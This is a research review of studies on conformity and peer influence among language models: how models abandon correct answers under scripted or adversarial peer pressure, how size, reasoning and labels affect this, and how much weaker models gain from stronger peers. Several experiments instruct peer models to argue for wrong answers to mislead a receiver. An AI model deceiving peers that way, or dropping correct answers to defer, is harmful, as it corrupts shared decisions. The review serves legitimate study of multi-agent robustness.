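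An experiment with twelve models could detect a strong correlation but would often miss a moderate one. The correlation would have to be about −0.6 or stronger to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true value were −0.5, an experiment of this size would detect it only about 40% of the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 30 models. These estimates are probably optimistic because they treat the models as independent, although models from the same family have much in common.

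Soffer and colleagues did find a significant relationship between size and conformity when they asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering. Average conformity fell to 6.7%, and the correlation strengthened to −0.778. When one of the seven participants gave the right answer, all four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed less, by 0.6 to 3.5 points, while five of the eight smaller models conformed more.

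They conclude that larger models yield less because they can solve more of the questions. That is plausible, but this experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of size, since the larger models were almost always the more accurate ones. Without reasoning, accuracy predicted conformity no better than size did (−0.448, also not significant). Hussain and Nielbo found that conformity followed accuracy, and their comparison is more informative because size and accuracy were less closely linked across its many model families.

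The two experiments' results may also differ because only one included very small models. In that experiment, Llama-3.2-3B conformed 40.8% of the time, while no other model in the group of 12 exceeded 16.9%. Hussain and Nielbo tested nothing below 14 billion parameters, so they would have missed any benefit of size that appears only among very small models.

### Questions near the limit of a model's ability

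Hussain and Nielbo found the strongest correlation when they compared subjects. They averaged the results of all 23 models in each of the 57 MMLU subjects, and conformity was much lower in subjects with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.92). Lucky guesses probably contribute to this, since they make up more of the right answers in hard subjects. But the result also suggests that the same model can be firm in one subject and easy to sway in another.

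Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, found the same pattern in a test that largely avoids lucky guesses. They tested 12 open models that accept images, ranging from 3 to 34 billion parameters, on simple visual tasks modelled on psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s. In one task, the model sees three coloured squares and has to decide which of two matches the third. They used only images that the model answered correctly with near certainty on its own, then added up to ten scripted participants who all chose the other square.

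Making the colours more alike made the task harder. Qwen2.5-32B's conformity rose with this difficulty (a rank correlation of 0.97), even though the model had been right about every image when it answered alone. Across all the models, difficulty predicted conformity on each of the three tasks, but a model's confidence in the right answer did not. More confident models tended to conform less on the line and dot tasks, but the effect was just short of statistical significance.

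Bellina and colleagues say in their abstract that larger models conform less on simple tasks but remain vulnerable at the limit of their competence. In their discussion, however, they describe "comparable conformity patterns" in small and large models. The evidence that larger models remain vulnerable is therefore better than the evidence that they conform less on simple tasks. Both claims would fit the other results if ability protects a model mainly by making more questions easy for it. A stronger model would then lose fewer right answers than a weaker one on the same test, but could be just as easy to sway on a test that is as hard for it as the first was for the weaker model.

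### The newest models

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six much newer models: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model had to fill in the blank in ten sentences, such as one about the "____ destruction of the rainforest" going ahead despite protests.

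The researchers asked each model to fill each blank 100 times. For example, GPT-6 Luna's most frequent word for the rainforest sentence was "relentless". They then offered pairs of possible words, along with two that fit poorly, and recorded how often the model chose each. Finally, they repeated the question, adding a list of other participants who all preferred the word the model had chosen less often.

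With ten participants, the models chose that word an average of 49 percentage points more often if they had sometimes written it themselves. The increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the researchers paired a model's favourite word with one it had never written, the average increase was 30 points if the two were close in meaning, 24 if they were somewhat further apart, and zero if their meanings were largely different.

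A group can still strongly sway the newest models between plausible answers, but the models resist implausible ones almost completely. None of the plausible words was marked wrong, so switching between them isn't a mistake, and other people's preferences are reasonable evidence about which word fits best. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often these models would abandon a correct answer to a factual question, or whether they would do so less than older models.

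### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

To judge whether a stronger model's resistance is useful, we also need to know how it responds when it is wrong and its peers are right. A model that never changed its answer would keep all its correct answers, but it would also keep all its wrong ones.

Qu and colleagues compared the two situations in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 2,500 multiple-choice questions. When the six scripted peers were split, three chose the right answer and the other three each chose a different wrong one. Each model saw its own first answer and the peers' answers.

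| Model | Corruption, split peers (%) | Corruption, all peers wrong (%) | Recovery, split peers (%) | Recovery, all peers right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 95.5 | 55.6 | 98.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 | 61.3 | 24.4 | 39.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 | 18.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 | 79.6 | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| Combined | 15.6 | 62.9 | 32.7 | 51.5 |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. When a model's peers were unanimous rather than split, corruption (switching from a right answer to a wrong one) rose by 47.3 percentage points, while recovery (switching from wrong to right) rose by only 18.8.

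The choice of baseline exaggerates this difference. Split peers already favour the right answer, because three of them support it and only one supports each wrong answer. This baseline therefore already helps a mistaken model, which leaves less room for unanimous peers to help further, and gives a correct model good reason to keep its answer. When the two unanimous conditions are compared directly, the gap shrinks to 62.9% against 51.5%. Qwen2.5-7B followed the group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong.

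Models are not always easier to mislead than to correct, and those tested by Hussain and Nielbo were easier to correct. On MMLU, they adopted the answer of four correct peers on 59.6% of the questions they had got wrong, but adopted the answer of four wrong peers on only 22.8% of those they had got right. The figures were 70.0% and 54.8% on GPQA, and about 94% and 71% on SimpleQA. These models were larger than those of Qu and colleagues and did not see their own first answers, and either difference could have affected the results.

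Size also explains little of the difference between the models in the table. All four have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, yet their corruption rates ranged from 18.4% to 95.5% when their peers unanimously gave a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B was by far the hardest to mislead but also the hardest to correct, accepting only 5.0% of the corrections offered.

Hussain and Nielbo found a milder version of this pattern across their 23 models. On MMLU, more accurate models were more resistant to wrong peers (correlation of +0.67) but less receptive to correct ones (−0.42). On GPQA, the correlations were +0.51 and −0.32, although the second was not significant. On SimpleQA, accuracy was not related to either resistance or receptiveness.

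One reason may be that strong and weak models make different kinds of mistakes. A weak model is often wrong because it is guessing, so it has little basis for keeping its answer. A strong model guesses less often, and a larger share of its mistakes may come from false information it has learned or wrong answers that look convincing. If so, stronger models would accept fewer corrections even if they treated peers the same way weaker models do.

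### The trade-off between resistance and receptivity

Developers can try to make a model more resistant by changing its instructions. Hussain and Nielbo tested six such methods, four from earlier research and two of their own, each with both wrong and correct peers. The table shows the average change on MMLU in percentage points.

| Method | What it changes | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|
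| Devil's Advocate | One of the four peers gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | The model should focus on the question and the facts | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Empowered Persona | The model is a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Reflection | The model should reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | The model should change its answer only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 |
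| Reasoning first | The model works through the question step by step before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The first five methods all required an immediate answer. Hussain and Nielbo plotted resistance against receptivity for these methods and for no intervention, and the six points lay close to a downward-sloping straight line. The line explained 88% of the variation in resistance on MMLU, 80% on GPQA and 90% on SimpleQA. On MMLU, it implies that a method loses about two points of receptivity for each point of resistance it gains, but Question Distillation lost only slightly more receptivity than it gained in resistance.

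Hussain and Nielbo designed Anchored Reconsideration to improve both rates, but it fell on the line too. Their explanation is that a confident wrong peer and a confident right peer look the same to a model that can't check the answer. An instruction can make the model rely more on its first impression, but it can't give the model the information to tell when that impression is wrong.

Losing two points of correction for each point of resistance can still be worthwhile, because the two rates apply to different questions. Suppose a model alone gets 750 of 1,000 questions right. Its peers are unanimously wrong on 75 of those 750 and unanimously right on 25 of the other 250. With the average changes above, Reflection would save about six right answers and lose about four corrections. If the peers were unanimously right on 100 of the 250 instead, it would still save about six answers but lose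 about 15 corrections. More resistance therefore makes the most sense for a strong model among weak peers, and the least for a model whose peers can often correct it.

Qu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with other prompts. When they added a step in which the model reflected on the whole conversation, corruption under unanimous wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, but recovery under unanimous correct peers also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%. Reflection often returned the model to its first answer. It reversed a larger share of the harmful changes than of the helpful ones, but still undid many good corrections.

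### When reasoning first helps

Reasoning first was the only method that raised both resistance and receptivity on MMLU, although neither increase was statistically significant. On GPQA it raised resistance by 4.7 points and lowered receptivity by 10.0. On SimpleQA it raised resistance by 5.9 points and lowered receptivity by 7.3, much like the other methods.

Hussain and Nielbo then divided the MMLU subjects into 20 where a model can usually derive the answer, such as mathematics, physics and formal logic, and 37 that mostly require recall. In the first group, reasoning raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. In the second group, it changed neither rate by more than 1.3 points. The benefit didn't come from easier questions, since average accuracy was 66.0% in the first group and 79.2% in the second.

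They argue that a successful derivation gives the model evidence independent of its peers, so it can reject a wrong group and accept a right one. Reasoning can't recover a forgotten fact, and the models probably failed to complete many of the derivations that GPQA requires. In the logic-puzzle groups of Wu and colleagues, the stronger models escaped wrong majorities more often than a weak teammate did, and they also had a way to check their answers.

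The researchers divided the subjects after seeing the overall results, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. To guard against this, they gave the written rule to someone who knew nothing about the study, and that person classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. The gain in receptivity is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

Reasoning clearly led to more right answers in these subjects, but the experiment doesn't show that it made models better at judging their peers. The models gave their original answers immediately, and Hussain and Nielbo did not test them with reasoning but no peers. A model could therefore get an algebra question wrong at first, solve it by working through the steps, and count as having accepted a correction even if the peers made no difference. The gain in resistance is similarly uncertain, because some of the original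 right answers may have been lucky guesses that the model could derive once it had time.

In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning made models less likely to abandon correct answers but also less likely to fix wrong ones. Corruption under unanimous wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 36.5%, and recovery under correct peers fell from 52.7% to 32.5%. The questions included logical deduction, where models could in principle derive the answer, but these models were small and may have reasoned badly. The models also saw their earlier reasoning when they answered again. With reasoning, they kept their original wrong answer 50.3% of the time despite six correct peers, compared with 27.4% without it. A derivation helps a model resist bad advice even if the derivation is unsound, so it makes the model more receptive to good advice only when the model can find its own mistake.

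### Whether training helps

Training could in principle teach a model when to trust its peers, which a single instruction can't do. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called KAIROS to test this in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*. In its quiz, the model sees how several scripted peers answered earlier questions and how they answer the current one. The earlier answers show how often each peer agreed with the model, which may affect how much the model trusts that peer.

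The KAIROS benchmark chooses peers' answers based on each model's own answers. If the model is right, each peer either repeats the model's answer or gives a wrong one, which may be the most or least plausible of the wrong options. If the model is wrong, a peer may repeat the mistake, give another wrong answer or give the right one. The benchmark measures how many right answers the model keeps and how many wrong ones it corrects.

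Song and colleagues tried to improve five models with special prompts, with training on example answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. The best overall performance came from reinforcement learning in which the models practised with peers, reasoned freely and received a reward for the right final answer. Yet these models were less robust to their peers than the original ones. Song and colleagues define robustness as the relative change in accuracy when peers are present:

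(accuracy with peers − accuracy alone) / accuracy alone

When training makes a model more accurate, this measure can fall even if the model is no easier to mislead, because the model starts with more right answers it could abandon and fewer wrong ones it could correct.

The peers in KAIROS also don't improve along with the model. The benchmark picks each peer's behaviour at random from three equally likely types, only one of which leads to the right answer, so a peer is right about a third of the time however accurate the model becomes. An accurate model has little to gain from such peers on average, so training that raises accuracy can be worthwhile even if this measure drops. The model's rates of keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones better show whether it has learned to use its peers well.

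## When a large and a small model disagree, which one gives way?

Size alone doesn't predict which model gives way. When Laustsen and colleagues had live models disagree in pairs, Gemma models with 4 and 27 billion parameters moved each other about equally far. Between Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, the smaller one gave way much more. How far a model moved depended more on the model itself than on its opponent.

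These questions were judgement calls with two possible answers and little that either model could check. Other experiments suggest that more capable models do tend to be more persuasive, and that a peer's stated job title or model family can affect how much weight a model gives the peer's answer.

### How far one exchange moves a model

Laustsen and colleagues tested seven open models on three tasks: deciding whether a statement is positive or negative, deciding whether a short text is sarcastic, and answering yes-or-no questions that require common sense. When two models gave a text different labels, the receiver saw both labels and both short explanations, then chose again. The researchers ran each step ten times because a model may label the same text differently between runs.

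Their influence score measures how much more likely the receiver becomes to give the peer's label, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. Suppose the receiver, working alone, calls a text sarcastic in 4 runs out of 10 and literal in the other 6, while its peer always calls it sarcastic. The researchers pair the receiver's "literal" answers with the peer's arguments for "sarcastic" and ask the receiver again ten times. If it now says "sarcastic" 9 times, the probability has risen from 0.4 to 0.9. The largest possible increase was 0.6, so the score is 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83. A score of 1 means the receiver always ends up giving the peer's label.

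If the model instead says "sarcastic" only once, the probability has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1. Laustsen and colleagues call this change of −0.3 backfire, because the peer's argument seems to have strengthened the receiver's original view.

A single disagreement usually had a large effect. Most influence scores were above 0.5, and many were above 0.75. When the researchers tested the four largest models in every combination, Gemma-27B gave way the most, with average scores of 0.78 to 0.89 depending on the task. The smallest of the four, gpt-oss-20b, gave way the least on the sarcasm task, with an average of 0.28, and was also one of the most persuasive.

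Average scores varied about twice as much between receivers as between peers (standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10), so the receiver seems to matter more than the peer. Four models is a small sample, but each receiver's scores also stayed fairly similar whichever peer it faced.

### Large against small

The researchers paired a larger and a smaller model from each of three families to study the effect of model size. The table shows influence scores averaged over the three tasks.

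| Pair | Smaller model moved by larger | Larger model moved by smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4B and 27B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama, 8B and 70B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen, 7B and 72B | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Only the Qwen pair showed a clear advantage for the larger model. The Llama average doesn't show that the smaller Llama was easier to sway than the larger one on the common-sense questions but harder to sway on the sentiment task.

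Laustsen and colleagues found that larger models were not generally more persuasive when they looked only at pairs of different models. Larger models looked more persuasive when the analysis also included pairs made of two copies of one model. But two copies can disagree only about texts that the model labels inconsistently, so these pairs faced a different set of texts from the others.

Backfire was less common than influence, occurring in about 15% of interactions on the sarcasm task, 12% on the common-sense questions and 7% on the sentiment task. Smaller peers provoked stronger backfire, most clearly in the Gemma and Qwen pairs. Laustsen and colleagues suggest that a receiver may treat a poor explanation as further evidence that its own answer was right.

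A simpler possibility is that some of the backfire against small peers shows only that large models kept their original answers. In the example above, the researchers asked the model again only after runs in which it had said "literal". If it repeated that answer all ten times, the probability of "sarcastic" would fall from 0.4 to zero, and the model would get a backfire score of −0.4 just for keeping its answer. Backfire also can't appear when a receiver never gave the peer's label on its own, because the probability of that label is already zero.

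### What keeps an answer in place

Three further experiments on the sarcasm task help explain the shifts. Two used Llama-70B and Qwen-72B, which are almost the same size but differed greatly in how far they shifted.

| What the receiver saw | Llama-70B moved by Qwen-72B | Qwen-72B moved by Llama-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers with explanations | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Only the peer's answer and explanation | 0.53 | 0.76 |
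| Both answers without explanations | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Qwen-72B barely moved under normal conditions, but it followed Llama readily when it couldn't see its own earlier answer. Its backfire score also shrank from −0.58 to −0.03, as we would expect if most of the backfire came from Qwen repeating the answer in front of it. Qwen also moved more without explanations, so its own written reasons probably helped it keep its position. Llama-70B moved almost as far without an explanation as with one, so most of its movement didn't depend on Qwen's argument.

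In the third experiment, the researchers swapped the answers and explanations of Llama-70B and gpt-oss-20b, so each model saw the other's as its own and its own as the peer's. Llama's influence score fell from 0.58 to 0.43 and gpt-oss-20b's rose from 0.11 to 0.39. The scores would have stayed the same if only ownership mattered. Both models now gave more weight to what gpt-oss-20b had written, although it has less than a third of Llama's parameters.

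Explanations from gpt-oss-20b averaged 23 words, compared with 7 for Llama. The gpt-oss-20b explanations usually gave reasons, while Llama's often did little more than state a label. The swap can't show whether the better reasons or the extra words made the difference.

In other debates, who gave an answer can still affect how models weigh it. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) found this bias in models from several families, which mostly deferred too readily to peers. Hiding who had said what removed most of the bias.

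### Why competence seems to offer so little protection

The results from Laustsen and colleagues seem to conflict with the evidence that more accurate models are harder to talk out of correct answers. Models that answered consistently when alone were often the easiest to influence. Across the four largest models and three tasks, consistency and susceptibility had a rank correlation of 0.61. On the sarcasm task, Gemma-27B gave the same label in all ten runs for about 98% of the texts, yet its average influence score as a receiver was 0.89.

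But a model with a strong preference for one label will be consistent whether or not it can recognise sarcasm, and it has no good reason to keep its answer when a peer disagrees. Gemma-27B always gave one particular label to 91.6% of the sarcasm texts, although the true labels are split almost evenly, so it can have been right on at most about 62% of them.

A model's preference for one label can greatly affect the scores, as Llama-8B's results show. When Llama-70B argued for the label that Llama-8B rarely used, the influence score was 0.00 across 21,000 texts. When it argued for the usual label, the scores were between 0.84 and 0.93. Both models had always given the rare label to 369 texts, yet when the researchers showed Llama-8B this agreement and asked again, the probability of that label fell by 0.83. Since the models already agreed, the new prompt alone was enough to move Llama-8B back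 toward its usual label.

The overall score for this pair is also a rough summary, because the researchers gave seven kinds of disagreement equal weight in the average, even though two of them contained only 20 and 7 texts for Llama-8B.

The influence score also doesn't depend on which model was right. With two possible labels, exactly one of two disagreeing models is right. Suppose a large and a small model disagree about 100 texts and the large one is right about 70. An influence score of 0.3 could mean that the large model gave way on the 30 texts it had labeled wrong. It could also mean that it abandoned 30 of its 70 correct answers and kept all 30 wrong ones.

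Laustsen and colleagues compared performance before and after the exchange using F1, which combines precision and recall. Small models gained more from large peers than large models gained from small ones. Two models can therefore influence each other to a similar degree while only one benefits. The exchange helped most on the sarcasm task and generally lowered performance on the sentiment task, where the models had less to gain.

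*When Order Matters* (2026) examined debates in which one strong and two weak models spoke in turn, and found that greater ability went with greater influence. When the strong model spoke last, each extra percentage point of capability gap was associated with 0.90 points more influence for it, and the group's final accuracy also tended to be higher when the gap was larger. The strong model was at a disadvantage when it spoke last rather than first, but the disadvantage shrank as the gap grew.

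The same model may conform more on some tasks than on others. For each of the twelve models in their experiment, Soffer and colleagues ranked nine tasks by how hard they were for the other eleven. This ranking helped to predict on which tasks the model would conform most (an average rank correlation of 0.48). A large model may resist a small one on a physics problem but follow it on a question about tone.

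### Are more capable models more persuasive?

Receivers usually aren't told how capable their peers are, but they may be able to infer it from the quality of their peers' arguments. *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025; not the *Debate or Vote* team) tested this with debates about five policy questions, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. The debaters argued fixed positions for three turns. After each turn, GPT-4o, acting as a neutral moderator, picked the most persuasive debater.

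The study used four pairs of larger and smaller models: GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku, Qwen2.5-14B and 7B, and Qwen2.5-7B and 3B. In one-against-one debates, the moderator sided with the larger model in about 67% of turns. When the larger model faced two debaters using the smaller one, the moderator still sided with it in about 62% of turns.

That result is better than it may seem, because a moderator that picked one of the three debaters at random would choose the lone debater only a third of the time. When all three debaters used the same model, the side with two debaters won between 62% and 65% of turns, slightly less than the 67% expected from random picks. Random picks would therefore be enough to produce the majority's advantage, which Choi and colleagues interpret as conformity.

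The advantage of larger models depended heavily on one pair. In one-against-one debates, Qwen2.5-7B won 83% of turns against Qwen2.5-3B, while the larger models in the other three pairs won only 57% to 63%. Choi and colleagues suggest that very small models argue too poorly to persuade the moderator. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that very weak debaters are unpersuasive, but weaker evidence that each further increase in ability makes a model more persuasive.

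The moderator also had no answer of its own to defend, and the policy questions had no right answers. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested questions that do have right answers. One model, the receiver, read short answers from five peers and then made the final decision. Some peers were adversaries instructed to argue for a particular wrong answer, while the others tried to answer correctly. The receiver did not see which models its peers were.

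The table shows the receiver's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with ten options per question. In every column but the first, three of the five peers were adversaries.

| Receiver | No adversaries (%) | Qwen2.5-7B adversaries (%) | Qwen2.5-14B adversaries (%) | Gemma-3-12B adversaries (%) | GPT-4o adversaries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1 | 29.9 | 22.6 | 22.2 | 25.2 |
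| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.6 | 37.4 | 31.3 | 32.0 | 35.1 |

Within the Qwen family, the larger adversaries did much more harm. Both receivers lost 9.1 points to the 7B adversaries. Against the 14B adversaries, the smaller receiver lost 16.5 points and the larger one 15.3. The receiver's ability made little difference to the number of points lost, though the smaller receiver lost a larger share of its starting accuracy to the 14B adversaries (42%, compared with 33%).

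On MMLU-Pro, when one of the five peers was an adversary, using Qwen2.5-14B instead of Qwen2.5-7B as the adversary lowered the smaller receiver's accuracy by only 1.2 points. Ko and colleagues describe a case in which one such adversary outweighed four peers with the right answer, but such cases were probably uncommon on these questions, given the small average drop.

GPT-4o was the most accurate model when each answered MMLU-Pro questions alone, yet it did less harm as an adversary than Qwen2.5-14B. Ko and colleagues suggest that receivers are more easily persuaded by arguments from their own model family. However, Gemma-3-12B comes from a different developer and did about as much harm to both Qwen receivers as Qwen2.5-14B did. Models may also differ in how well they follow an instruction to argue for something false, which an accuracy score wouldn't measure.

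The length of an argument may also contribute. In a separate test with one adversary, Ko and colleagues extended its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. On questions about social bias, this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 3 to 4 points. The larger Qwen2.5-14B lost about 10 points when the text contained enough information to answer the question, but almost nothing when the right response was that the answer was unknown. More capable adversaries also tended to write longer explanations, though usually by fewer than ten words.

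Larger receivers were not always safer. In one task, the model had to decide whether it needed an external tool to handle a user's request, a yes-or-no judgement much like those in the experiments by Laustsen and colleagues. Against three Qwen2.5-14B adversaries, the 7B receiver scored 28.0% on this task and the 14B receiver scored 8.8%.

### Job titles and model families

Some multi-agent systems tell models about one another's roles, which may change who gives way. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had pairs of models rate the sentiment of film reviews, see each other's ratings and revise their own. When both were GPT-4.1-nano, the one introduced as a "junior trainee" moved its rating towards its partner's in 59% of trials, while the "senior expert and team leader" did so in 24%.

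Barkett then paired GPT-4.1-nano with the less capable GPT-3.5-turbo. When the stronger model had the senior title, it deferred in 37% of trials and the weaker one in 78%. When the weaker model had the senior title, both deferred in about 75%. Barkett concludes that differences in capability outweigh status. That fits the weaker model, which deferred about as often with either title, but the stronger model deferred about twice as often when the weaker one was senior.

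GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker model, may also change its ratings readily with any partner, as Gemma-27B gave way to every peer it was tested with. Its high rate of change therefore does not necessarily show that it recognised a better judge.

Soffer and colleagues tested labels that don't directly indicate ability. They started from their experiment in which seven scripted peers each gave only a letter, with no reasoning. Without labels, the 12 models conformed 13.3% of the time. The researchers then told each model which group it belonged to and gave every peer a group label.

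| Labels | Conformity to the model's own group (%) | Conformity to the other group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or green group | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI assistant or human | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| The model's own family or GPT | 16.4 | 6.9 |

Conformity was 3.1 points higher when peers were labelled as coming from the model's own family than when they were unlabelled, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Ten of the 12 models conformed more to their own family. One exception was Llama-3.2-3B, which was by far the most conformist model without labels and conformed less often with any label. When Soffer and colleagues left it out, the increase was 4.4 points and clearly significant. Because they removed it after seeing the results, this is weaker evidence than a planned comparison, so it is plausible but unproven that models conform more to their own family.

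The drop in conformity when peers were labelled as coming from another family is better established (13.3% to 6.9%, p = 0.007). The other family was always GPT, so if models defer to peers they believe to be more capable, the label might have been expected to increase conformity, at least among the smallest receivers. Because GPT was the only outside family used, a reaction to GPT models can't be separated from a reaction to outsiders in general. A general reaction seems more likely, since the colour groups produced an even larger drop although they carry no information about ability.

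Some labels that suggest trustworthiness do increase influence. In a separate test, describing peers who gave wrong answers as safety-aligned or safety-audited raised conformity to 19.6%, while describing them as lacking these credentials lowered it to 6.2%. The models could not check the credentials, which were also unrelated to skill at answering the questions.

Family labels also changed the effect of a single correct peer. Conformity to the wrong answer rose to 21.6% when the correct peer was labeled GPT and the six wrong peers were labeled as members of the model's own family. It fell to 3.2% when the labels were swapped.

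Asking the models to reason before answering weakened these effects. Conformity was 6.7% without labels, 8.1% when all the wrong peers were labelled as coming from the model's own family, and 4.7% when they were all labelled as GPT models. Neither labelled rate differed significantly from the unlabelled one. Naming each peer's family in a mixed debate is therefore riskiest when models answer immediately, because a lone correct model from another family may make its peers more likely to keep the wrong answer.

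## How much does a weaker model gain from a stronger peer?

A weaker model can gain a lot. In maths experiments by Nilayam and colleagues, reading a stronger peer's solution once usually raised the weaker model's accuracy by at least three quarters of the gap between them. Weaker peers added almost nothing on average. But the groups rarely did much better than their stronger model alone, and debate used far more computation.

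### Isolating the peer's contribution

The experiments used groups of three, whose members revised their answers four times. For every pairing of a receiver and a peer, Nilayam and colleagues ran four groups on the same questions:

- three copies of the receiver
- three copies of the peer
- two copies of the receiver and one honest peer
- the same mixed group, with an instruction to the peer to defend a wrong answer

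The capability gap is the difference in accuracy between the two same-model groups before any discussion. The group of three receivers also shows how much their answers change without the peer. After one exchange, for example, three copies of GPT-4.1 corrected 26.6% of their wrong answers. When Gemini-2.5-Flash replaced the third copy, GPT-4.1 corrected 41.8%, so only about 15 percentage points came from having Gemini in the group.

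The gain from a peer is therefore the difference between two changes in accuracy:

gain = receivers' change in the mixed group − receivers' change in the same-model group

In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, an earlier paper on some of the same groups, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) report that the accuracy of Llama-70B receivers grouped with GPT-OSS-120B rose from 43.8% to 69.8% after one exchange, while that of three copies of Llama fell from 44.3% to 42.0%. Relative to the all-Llama group, the gain is 26.0 + 2.3 = 28.3 points.

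A formula from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives the break-even point between recovery and corruption. Revising lowers accuracy if the starting accuracy is above

recovery / (recovery + corruption)

In a group of its own copies, Llama-70B had a recovery rate of 3.0% and a corruption rate of 8.8%, so its break-even accuracy was about 25%. Its accuracy started well above that and fell. With GPT-OSS-120B in the group, recovery rose to 51.4% and corruption fell to 6.5%, raising the break-even point to about 89%. The break-even formula assumes that both rates stay constant across rounds, but here they changed, and the receivers levelled off at about 71% accuracy.

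Each receiver in the same-model group still reads two other responses, so the group is not quite a reflection control. But the copies ran with as little random variation as possible, so they often agreed from the start. In one such group, three copies of Gemma-3-12B got exactly the same questions right. A mistaken receiver in a mixed group therefore often saw another copy give the same answer and only the peer give a different one.

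### Results for twelve pairings

Nilayam and colleagues first tested nine pairings, then added three with Qwen-7B as the receiver. The table shows the results after one exchange. "Hard maths" is the set of 262 competition problems.

| Receiver | Peer | Task | Gap (points) | Receptivity (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-7B | Hard maths | −9.7 | 14.7 | +1.0 |
| Qwen-7B | Llama-8B | GSM8K | −4.8 | 36.9 | +0.6 |
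| Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4.1 | Hard maths | −3.5 | 32.5 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Hard maths | +3.5 | 83.3 | +4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Hard maths | +4.3 | 83.1 | +4.8 |
| Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | GSM8K | +4.8 | 78.5 | +3.6 |
| Qwen-72B | GPT-OSS-120B | Hard maths | +14.7 | 63.0 | +11.1 |
| Llama-1B | Gemma-2B | GSM8K | +23.3 | 17.9 | +5.0 |
| Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | Hard maths | +36.0 | 71.0 | +28.2 |
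| *Added later:* Qwen-7B | Qwen-72B | Hard maths | +7.1 | 52.2 | +3.4 |
| *Added later:* Qwen-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Hard maths | +9.1 | 62.2 | +7.9 |
| *Added later:* Qwen-7B | GPT-OSS-120B | Hard maths | +21.5 | 60.4 | +16.9 |

In the original nine pairings, models gained an average of 9.58 points with a stronger peer and 0.49 points with a weaker one. Llama-70B accounts for much of the larger average; the other five receivers with stronger peers gained 5.9 points on average. The average for weaker peers is less certain because it comes from only three pairings, too few for the statistical test to find a significant effect, however consistent the results.

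Three pairs of models appear in the table in both roles, which allows a fairer comparison, and in each pair the weaker model gained more. GPT-4.1 gained 4.8 points from Gemini-2.5-Flash, while Gemini lost 0.1. Llama-8B gained 3.6 points from Qwen-7B, which gained 0.6. Qwen-7B gained 7.9 points from Gemma-3-12B, which gained 1.0. The weaker model didn't gain more just because it had more mistakes to correct. GPT-4.1 and Gemini began with similar error rates (24.1% and 20.6%), but GPT-4.1 accepted far more of the corrections its peer offered.

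### Gap times receptivity

Nilayam and colleagues summarise the results with a simple relation:

gain ≈ constant × positive gap × receptivity

The positive gap is zero whenever the peer is weaker. Across the original nine pairings, the product of this gap and receptivity explains 99.5% of the variation in gains, compared with 77.6% for the gap alone and 14.6% for receptivity alone. Llama-1B is the clearest case in which a large gap isn't enough. Its peer, Gemma-2B, was 23.3 points more accurate, but Llama-1B accepted few of Gemma-2B's correct answers and gained only 5.0 points.

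The later pairings with Gemma-3-12B and GPT-OSS-120B provided a test on results that had played no part in the fit. Nilayam and colleagues measured Qwen-7B's receptivity to Gemma and used it to predict the gain from GPT-OSS-120B:

1.088 × 21.50 × 0.6216 + 0.60 = 15.14 points

The actual gain was 16.92 points. The reverse prediction, which used receptivity to GPT-OSS-120B to estimate the gain from Gemma, was 6.59 points, and the actual gain was 7.89 points.

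The relation they state doesn't include the added 0.60, and without it the first prediction would be 14.5. But they fitted their line with an intercept, and refitting it to the nine published results gives an intercept of about 0.6, which reproduces both predictions.

These predictions test the gap much better than receptivity. Qwen-7B was about equally receptive to both peers, so only the gap changed. A line fitted to the gap alone, using the original pairings without Llama-1B, predicts a gain of about 17 points from GPT-OSS-120B, which is closer to the actual result than the published prediction was. Without Llama-1B, the gap alone also explains 99.3% of the variation, almost as much as the product does.

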